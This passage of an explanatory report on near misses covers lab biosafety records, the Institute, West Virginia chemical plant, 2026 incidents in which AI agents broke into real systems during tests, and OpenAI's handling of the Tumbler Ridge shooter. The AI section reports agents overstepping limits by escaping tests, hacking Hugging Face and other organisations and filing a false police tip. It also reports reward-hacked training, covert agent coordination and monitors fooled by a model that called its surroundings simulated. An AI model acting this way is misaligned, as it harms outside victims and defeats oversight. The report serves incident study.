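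A low infection rate is also a poor guide to how often safeguards fail. The US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, recorded incidents on 0.054% of entries to its level 4 laboratories in 2010 and 0.261% in 2011. The rate rose almost fivefold because staff had begun recording pinholes and small tears in their outer gloves, not because the laboratory had become more dangerous. With these records, the laboratory could identify poor gloves before one contributed to an infection.

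Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety specialist at the University of Chicago, called the CDC's findings good news but suggested that laboratories report routine exposures separately from thefts and losses. Some exposures are bound to happen, he argued, and treating them as security failures discourages people from admitting them.

The record is least informative about the accident people fear most, an infection that spreads outside the laboratory. The 11 recorded cases involved the bacterium that causes tularaemia, the fungus that causes valley fever, and Brucella. None of these normally spreads from person to person, so the fact that nobody infected anyone else is weak evidence of what would happen with a germ that does.

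## Institute, West Virginia: a chemical plant's leaks and an explosion, 1980–2011

Institute is a small community on the Kanawha River, nine miles west of Charleston, West Virginia. Its chemical plant made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. Union Carbide owned the plant, and its Indian subsidiary ran a similar one in Bhopal, where an MIC leak killed thousands of people in December 1984. The public learned only after that disaster that the Institute plant had leaked MIC too, and that Union Carbide's own safety staff had warned of a much worse accident there. Bayer, a later owner, still kept MIC at Institute in August 2008, when an explosion killed two workers and threw debris towards an MIC tank.

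### How a storage tank gets out of control

MIC reacts with water, giving off heat and gas. If a little water gets into a tank, the contents warm up, which makes the reaction go faster and produce more heat. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C rise. The heat a tank loses through its walls rises much more slowly, in proportion to the temperature difference between inside and outside.

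In a hypothetical tank standing in air at 0°C, chemicals at 20°C produce 2 units of heat a minute and lose 4, so they cool down. At 40°C they produce 8 and lose 8, so their temperature stays the same. At 60°C they produce 32 and lose only 12, so they keep getting hotter until someone cools them or they run out. Chemical engineers call this a runaway reaction. The pressure rises until a relief valve opens or the tank bursts.

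Refrigeration keeps an MIC tank well below the temperature at which a reaction can no longer be stopped, and gives staff time to act. Institute stored its MIC in refrigerated underground vessels. At Bhopal, staff had shut down the refrigeration months before the disaster. Union Carbide's investigators concluded that 120 to 240 gallons of water had entered the tank there, by accident or on purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped, according to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012).

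### Leaks and a warning before Bhopal

Early in 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the Institute plant's safety records showed 28 leaks of MIC between 1980 and 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* puts the total at hundreds of pounds and quotes an EPA spokesman as saying that the leaks were not the kind that had occurred at Bhopal.

Union Carbide disputed the EPA's figures. Federal law required the company to report any leak of more than one pound, and the EPA thought one spill had reached 840 pounds. Jackson Browning, the company's safety director, replied that this estimate was based on a mistake about which pipe had burst, and that the other 27 spills were too small to report. If each of those was under a pound, they totaled less than 27 pounds, and the disputed spill made up nearly all of the EPA's total.

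The leaks were poor evidence of how likely a disaster was, because a dripping pipe and an overheating tank are different failures. A plant could have many dripping pipes without a tank ever coming close to overheating.

The company's safety staff had considered the second danger in a survey of the MIC unit at Institute. Managers received the results on 11 September 1984, less than three months before water got into the tank at Bhopal. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, an analysis on a campaign website, the surveyors warned that cooling water could leak from a condenser into the storage tanks and start a runaway reaction. They also doubted that staff would respond quickly enough to save the tank. No water had got into the tanks at Institute, so the survey was a warning about a hazard and not a near miss.

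Henry Waxman, a California congressman who chaired a House subcommittee on health and the environment, released the survey's findings about four months after the company received them. Browning answered that a "simple change in procedures" had removed the risk at Institute, and that the company had "no reason to share" the report with Bhopal, which did not use the cooling system in question (Los Angeles Times, *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*).

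The surveyors' other concern, that staff would respond too late, applied to any tank of MIC, even if Browning had a point about how the water might get in. Whatever the source of the water, managers at Bhopal could have asked how soon they would notice a reaction and what they would do about it. Union Carbide did not tell the sister plant, whereas United had at least sent a notice to all its own crews in 1974. Sharing the report might not have prevented the disaster, because managers who had gone without refrigeration for months might have ignored a memo too.

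### What Bhopal changed and what the leaks added

After Bhopal, Union Carbide shut the MIC unit at Institute for several months and installed $5 million worth of safety equipment, according to the National Academies. On 11 August 1985, pressure built up in a tank of another chemical, aldicarb oxime, and a valve failed. A cloud 200 yards wide spread over the town. The Los Angeles Times' *Scores Hurt by Leaking Chemicals* reported that it injured six employees and that almost 200 residents sought treatment. *Partial list of Institute plant accidents*, by the CBG Network, which campaigns against Bayer, says the authorities cut the company's fine from $32,000 to $4,400 when it agreed to buy an accident simulator for training.

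The following year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act requires companies to tell federal, state and local governments which hazardous chemicals they store, use and release, as the journalist Mike Tony explains in the Charleston Gazette-Mail.

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to prevent chemical accidents. The amendments led to the EPA's Risk Management Program, which requires companies to analyse what could go wrong at a plant and prepare for it. They also created the Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency modelled on the NTSB. *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2009) traces the Board to work that Waxman's subcommittee began with a hearing in West Virginia 11 days after Bhopal.

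The order of events suggests that Bhopal did most to bring about these laws. Some of the leaks had been in the plant's records for four years without affecting any rule, and Congress and the EPA did not press the company about its safety record until Bhopal prompted them to. Once public, the leaks and the survey made it harder to argue that such an accident could happen only in India. The cloud of August 1985 probably mattered more, since it sent Americans to hospital the year before the first law passed, but because it hurt people, it was not a near miss. Nothing in this record suggests that the near misses would have led to either law without Bhopal.

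The 1986 law would not have brought the September survey to light either, because it covers chemicals and releases, not a company's internal concerns. It lets local officials demand information for their emergency plans, but not review a plant's safety programme or take part in its accident investigations.

### August 2008: an explosion near the MIC tank

By 2008 Institute was the only site in the United States that still stored large quantities of methyl isocyanate (MIC). Bayer, which had bought the plant in 2002, used some of it to make the insecticide methomyl. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) reconstructs how the plant's 2008 explosion happened.

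Staff at the methomyl unit disposed of leftover methomyl by breaking it down in hot solvent in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater. When the vessel was hot enough, the methomyl broke down as it arrived and could not build up. On the night of 28 August, staff were restarting the unit after a long shutdown, using a new control system they had too little training on. Faulty equipment had left much more methomyl than usual in the waste liquid. Operators bypassed safety devices and pumped the liquid in before filling the vessel with clean solvent and heating it. The methomyl then broke down in a runaway reaction that produced gas faster than the vents could release it. Two employees went to find out why the pressure was rising, and the vessel exploded as they approached. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later.

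The 5,700-pound vessel flew north-east into the production unit. A tank of MIC stood about 70 feet away to the south-west, behind a steel blast shield. Debris hit the shield, which also protected the tank from the heat of a fire that burned for more than four hours, and the tank was undamaged. It could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of MIC and contained nearly 14,000 that night, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Multiple safety failures identified in chemical explosion*.

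The explosion was an accident for the workers and a near miss for the town. The shield worked as a safeguard against the debris that reached it, but the direction in which the vessel flew was luck. The trade magazine EHS Today (2011) reported the Board's conclusion that, if the vessel had taken another path, pieces of it could have struck the piping on top of the tank and possibly released MIC.

Congressional staff went further and wrote that a hit on the tank "could have eclipsed" Bhopal, according to the Associated Press. That seems too strong, because the tank's 14,000 pounds (seven tons) was about a sixth of what escaped at Bhopal. But a university stood next to the plant, and even a much smaller release than Bhopal's could have killed many people.

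The right-to-know law was 22 years old at the time of the explosion, but local officials could not find out what was burning. When an emergency dispatcher asked whether the explosion was in the unit that made the insecticide, the guard at the gate said he was only allowed to confirm an emergency. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012), the record of an April 2009 hearing, includes a complaint that Bayer took nearly three hours to give specific information about the chemicals involved. The county sheriff had to rely on a deputy's relative at the plant for information. Officials told about 40,000 people to stay indoors as a precaution.

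### Security law and the debate about MIC

The Board planned a public meeting to explain its early findings. In January 2009 its investigators asked Bayer how much MIC it kept and whether it could use something else. Bayer invoked a 2002 maritime security law that restricts the release of "sensitive security information" about transport. Burton explains in *Courage, Bayer CropScience Style* that the law applied because the plant had a dock for barges.

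An internal presentation that month gave only one reason for seeking confidentiality, which was that the Board might use the documents to recommend that Bayer reduce or eliminate its MIC. A plant manager proposed talks with the Coast Guard, which enforces the law, that might "possibly discourage" the Board from asking for the information. The company soon decided that it could not refuse the Board, but might be able to stop it from discussing the information in public. In March it told the Board that many of the documents it had already handed over were sensitive. The number it called sensitive eventually reached about 2,000.

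The Board postponed its meeting. Its chairman, John Bresland, told the hearing that he and his investigators could have lost their jobs if they had disclosed protected information. James Watson, a Coast Guard admiral, looked at a request from Bayer's lawyer to remove references to equipment that handled MIC or chlorine, and saw no connection with transport security. Watson also said that a company could face a penalty for failing to mark sensitive information, but that he knew of no penalty for marking too much. Even an honest company would tend to mark too much under those incentives.

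The committee reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents and concluded that Bayer had engaged in a "campaign of secrecy". Stupak (2009) added in *Opening Statement* that the company had removed and destroyed the damaged blast shield, and that cameras pointing at the explosion site were not connected to a recorder.

In the written *Statement of William B. Buckner*, Bayer's president admitted that the company had acted partly from "a desire to prevent that public debate from occurring in the first place", but said it also had genuine security concerns. He denied that Bayer had withheld anything from the Board or asked it to cancel the meeting. He said nobody had told the guard to withhold information, and that Bayer had since set up direct lines to the emergency dispatchers. The company and the Board disagreed on other points.

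| Question | Bayer, April 2009 | Chemical Safety Board, January 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Did MIC escape? | The company knew of no evidence that it had | Broken pipes released some, which caught fire |
| Did air monitoring show that the neighbours were safe? | Yes, the company found no harmful chemicals | The MIC monitors near the unit were not working. The two working monitors at the fence were not downwind and could not detect MIC |
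| Were the security claims justified? | In part | No |

Without working monitors, nobody can establish what the neighbours breathed that night. Bayer was treating a lack of measurements as evidence of safety.

More than 250 people attended the Board's meeting in April 2009. In October, about nine months after Bayer first considered using the security label, Congress prohibited companies from using it to conceal violations, prevent embarrassment or delay the release of information that did not need protection for transport security.

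### How Bayer came to give up MIC

People living near the plant had campaigned against MIC since Bhopal. Union Carbide had a report on possible alternatives by April 1985, according to a National Academies timeline. DuPont, another manufacturer, later eliminated its own stocks. At the 2009 hearing, Buckner would not commit Bayer to doing the same.

Nick Crosby, who ran the site, argued that storing MIC was the safest option. If Bayer made it only as needed, each of the four production units would need its own small MIC plant, and these would have to start up and shut down repeatedly. Crosby agreed that starting up and shutting down were the most dangerous times in a chemical process, and the 2008 explosion had happened during a start-up. His argument was reasonable as long as Bayer kept making the same products.

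Bayer did not rebuild the methomyl unit. It dropped two of its MIC-based pesticides and spent more than $25 million on changes that included a large cut in the amount of MIC on site. In January 2011, the month the Board published its final report, the company announced that it would stop making the other two pesticides during 2012 and then end all production, use and storage of MIC. Congress had ordered a study of the alternatives, which cost $575,000. According to ISHN's *NAS completes study on toxic storage at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the study was not ready until May 2012, more than a year after Bayer had made its decision.

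The near miss had a clearer effect here than in the 1980s. The deaths of two men, caused by methomyl and a badly managed start-up, explain the Board's attention to training and procedures. The near miss with the MIC tank explains why Congress asked the Board how to reduce the danger from MIC and paid for a study of alternatives. But Congress also had Bhopal in mind, and the fatal explosion had already brought in investigators. If a smaller fault had endangered the tank without killing anyone or waking people in the valley, only the company might have known. It is also unclear how much Bayer's decision owed to political pressure and how much to the commercial prospects of the pesticides.

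### The Board and the rules in late 2026

The Chemical Safety Board still cannot fine anyone or order a repair. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million. In 2026 President Donald Trump again proposed ending its funding, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. The White House argued that the Board duplicates the work of the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replied that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke the rules, while the Board can look for causes that no rule covers. Congress had rejected earlier attempts to close the Board, and it was still publishing safety material in November 2026.

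The administration has also sought to weaken the Risk Management Program. Early in 2026 the Board warned that this would be "a significant step backwards". Proposals to strengthen the rules have made little progress. In July 2024 the Board recommended that the EPA and OSHA do more to make companies fit valves that workers can close from a safe distance. It had studied three disasters in 2019 in which workers could not safely reach the equipment to shut off the flow of chemicals. Both recommendations were still open in November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

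The Board is investigating another fatal accident at Institute. On 22 April 2026 workers at Catalyst Refiners, which was closing its plant there, pumped leftover chemicals into a wastewater tank. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. Two employees not involved in the job died after going towards the tank, one of them while pulling an unconscious supervisor away. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Toxic Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Catalyst Refiners, Inc* (2026) notes that the company had no written procedure for disposing of the chemicals this way and gave its workers no personal gas monitors.

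Five weeks later a chemical tank failed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and 11 people died. An inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). The Board made the finding public in August but had not yet determined why the tank failed.

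## AI agents, 2026: intrusions found months later in company logs

In 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training and tests. An agent is an AI model that can take actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms, as well as answer questions. The companies keep a log, or transcript, of each run, including the reasoning the model writes out as it works, so they had a detailed record of these events from the day they happened. In most cases nobody read it until weeks or months later. One company usually held nearly all the evidence about an intrusion, whereas the evidence about helicopters at Washington had been scattered among several organisations.

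### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

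On 19 July a security alert warned OpenAI of unusual activity in its research network. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

The models had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The models got out and searched for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

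OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the message board and a cybersecurity test, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software service that hosted the board. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face by 11 July.

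OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The May observation had stayed with one team, much as United's warning had stayed inside one airline in 1974. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning and used them on much of its training, but not on this test. When it later ran its current monitors on the logs, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

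### Anthropic searches its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Claude had attacked the same company in four of them, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

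In each test, Claude had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

Each of the three incidents involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and continued after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site that programmers use, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, and the model then entered that firm's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system, then stopped when it worked out that the system was real.

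Six of the 141,006 runs involved break-ins, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low for a single run but high for a company that runs so many tests. At that rate, another 100,000 runs like these would produce about four more break-ins. The rate applies only to tests with reduced safeguards and an open connection that nobody knew about, so it does not indicate how often Claude would attack somebody in ordinary use.

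The count was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the logs quickly, and the search missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January, the earliest of the four. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its intended target out of reach. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it. It then broke into an outside organisation's system, changed account settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when it had used up its computing budget.

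On 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic in a letter whether it could affirm that the first three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026). The company disclosed a fourth a week later.

By then Anthropic had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. Anthropic reported that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is a useful check, but it mainly shows that the search can detect similar cases. The company also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion.

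In September Axios reported on thousands of AI security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies provoke misbehaviour in adversarial tests, so a total that includes those tests along with real events cannot be compared with Anthropic's four cases.

### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

In early September, a group of outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say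 when, Fortune (2026) found.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was searching its own logs of billions of training and test runs. It found that an agent researching medical spending had broken into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents presented to the Australian parliament.

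| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the event |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where members of the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff see the email during a daily check |
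| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the incident |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in by Australian dates, or 84 days after 18 June, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the event. At least 29 more passed before it sent the email, and this second delay is harder to excuse because the company by then knew which government it had to tell. The government then took about nine days to pass the news to its own leaders. OpenAI contributed to that delay by writing to a general inbox, although a faster procedure within the government could have shortened it.

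Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The portal held statistics on health spending, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the information it reached "not particularly sensitive" but objected that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

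### Visa forms and a false murder tip

In October Anthropic disclosed a set of events, most of which looked less like hacking. One of its research models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that when the copy failed to load, the model went to the real State Department website and submitted the form there. It sent 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them.

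Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of the message: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police, who first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

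Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and reported it a week or two later, so most of the delay came from not looking sooner. In OpenAI's Medicare case, by contrast, at least a third of the delay came after the company knew. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

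The timing of the visa applications is more awkward for Anthropic because the model sent 19 of them in August, after the company had announced its first three incidents and while it was improving its monitoring. A search for break-ins might miss a model that used a public form as any visitor could.

OpenAI had also begun to publish reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In September it released six, according to Fortune, and announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such events.

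### Which events did harm

The events ranged from small but real harm to none at all. What kept each of them from getting worse also varied.

| Event | Known effects on others | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, private code and some internal data | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | User data copied in bulk and records deleted | No safeguard that Anthropic has described |
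| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems ran malicious software, and the model entered a security firm's database | The public site automatically removed the software |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Changed account settings and one person's information read | The computing budget ran out |
| Anthropic's research model | Access to one company's system | The model stopped |
| Medicare portal | Program files and some non-public data read | The portal held only statistics |
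| Visa applications | None known | Officials did not process them |
| Murder tip | None known | A spam filter |

The first four did limited harm. Anthropic's original account of the Opus 4.7 case mentioned access to several hundred rows of data, and only the September account added that the model had deleted records. A first report can therefore make an event look more like a near miss than it was.

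The other four are near misses, although the owners of the two systems that the agents entered had to investigate and repair their systems. The false tip is the most reassuring of the four, because a filter stopped it and detectives could still have checked it if the filter had failed. The research model's case is the least reassuring. In July Anthropic expressed cautious optimism about newer models because this one had stopped its attack. Researchers later reran the test from different points in the transcript, and the model continued its attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

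Investigators could not run this kind of check in the older cases, because they could not put the United crew back over Virginia a hundred times to see how often it would miss the mountain. They can come fairly close to that with an AI model, which makes a complete log of a near miss unusually valuable. The weakness of the reruns is that the model may behave differently if it detects that the situation is a reconstruction.

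### How the companies explained the behaviour

Anthropic at first blamed the faulty test set-up more than the model's tendencies. In its July report, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had read that it had no internet access, so it treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

Six weeks later the company largely withdrew this account. The account had relied on what Claude wrote about its own situation, and the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that it came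 from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuing a narrow task.

Anthropic blamed its early mistake partly on its wish to publish quickly. Such mistakes are a drawback of fast disclosure, but a small one here, because the July report gave other companies a reason to search their logs and Anthropic corrected the mistake in public.

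OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour partly to training. Some models had received rewards after using unintended methods to finish their tasks, which may have taught them to do the same in tests. The cybersecurity test made this worse because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that none of OpenAI's models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack.

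In nearly all of these cases, the agent could not complete its task as intended. Opus 4.7 and the research model had trouble reaching their fictional targets, and Opus 4.6 could neither reach its target nor quit. The visa form did not load, and another Australian agency had refused to provide the data that the Medicare agent was trying to get. OpenAI's message board also began this way in May, when agents that could not open the files they needed started asking one another for help. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for Claude's tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping. Together, the cases suggest that the models had not learned when to give up, a general fault that someone who had seen only one case could have mistaken for a loose connection or a broken form.

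In his letter, Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports his objection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also admits that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, although it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran.

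Casar also argued that outsiders could not evaluate Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attacks, because the company had not released the logs. A week later, Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its own checks, which showed that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents and that the safeguards in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. Anthropic has withheld other transcripts to protect the victims. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but an investigator who agrees to confidentiality should still be able to see them, and the company has since given METR access.

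### What each disclosure set off

The Hugging Face attack had the widest effects. OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible, paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It commissioned METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the models' behaviour, and they published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI also changed the procedure that had failed in June. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, they could let a test continue while the significance of an alert was unclear.

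The attack also led to searches elsewhere. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, for which the institute had deliberately provided internet access. State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena.

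Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and, for a shorter time, its internal ones. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company now uses an automatic monitor that can stop an agent from leaving a test. Its partners must check before every evaluation that the test is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, and tell the model where it may not go. Anthropic also gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts that extend beyond the period of the incidents.

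The wiki episode changed how OpenAI publishes incidents more than it changed the company's security. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. The company published its list later that month. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought a voluntary scheme was not enough. He wanted the law to ensure that the public would hear about the next incident, whichever company caused it.

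Australia closed the Medicare portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It set up a taskforce and an inquiry, which is to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why the government's security agencies did not notice the break-in. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The visa applications brought the strongest response from Washington, even though they did less damage than the earlier attacks. The White House's task force on advanced AI said companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) points out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it. Within a week the task force had put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting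 process, and three federal agencies had published voluntary guidance that covers near misses as well as incidents. Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access for models in testing.

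## Failed and blocked misuse of AI: what companies detect and whom they tell

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations suggested possible violence. Its staff had read the conversations and discussed what to do, but the company kept the record internal and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. By contrast, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, the logs mostly went unread for weeks or months.

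### From an automatic flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence. Software scans what users write and how they behave, using tools such as classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and blocklists. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Investigators then assess the risk against set criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

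Few cases get that far, and most leave no record that an outsider could see.

| What happens | Who outside OpenAI finds out |
|---|---|
| The software does not flag the conversation | Nobody |
| ChatGPT refuses a request or ends the chat | The user |
| A reviewer dismisses the flag | Nobody |
| OpenAI bans the user without a referral | The user |
| OpenAI refers the user to the police | The police, and perhaps the public if there is an arrest |
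| OpenAI describes the case in a public report | Everyone |

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that it would automatically end chats with users who fixate on violence, and it may pause the accounts of those who do so repeatedly.

OpenAI writes that most bans, including bans for violence, "happen directly between OpenAI and the user". A ban can therefore warn someone planning an attack that the company has noticed, without alerting the people who could stop it. After the ban, OpenAI may also lose track of the plan if the user moves to another company's chatbot or opens a new account.

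If one AI company detects a user who seems to be planning a shooting, another company that user turns to would probably get no warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, signed in March 2025. They share three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Information about a possible shooter doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The forum kept the agreement narrow so that members would receive information they could use.

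The forum also thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than compulsory reports to government. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal reporting duty that would include near misses, but only for extreme threats to national security.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and reviewers considered whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. They decided on a ban alone because they did not find "credible and imminent planning".

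The law firm Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations. According to the report, some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. It publicly confirmed the ban ten days after the killings. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed its staff had considered a referral.

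The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that it was not imminent in June. A weakness of requiring imminence is that it excludes the cases in which the police would have the most time to act. But a vague plan months before any attack is hard to tell apart from a fantasy, and nobody can know what the police would have done in this case.

The June ban also blocked one account without stopping the person who used it. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. A log that listed the ban as blocked misuse would therefore have overstated its effect.

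### What changed after the attack

Solomon and other ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. According to The Logic, they threatened to change the law quickly unless the company improved how it passed concerns to the police. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which OpenAI's software flags violence.

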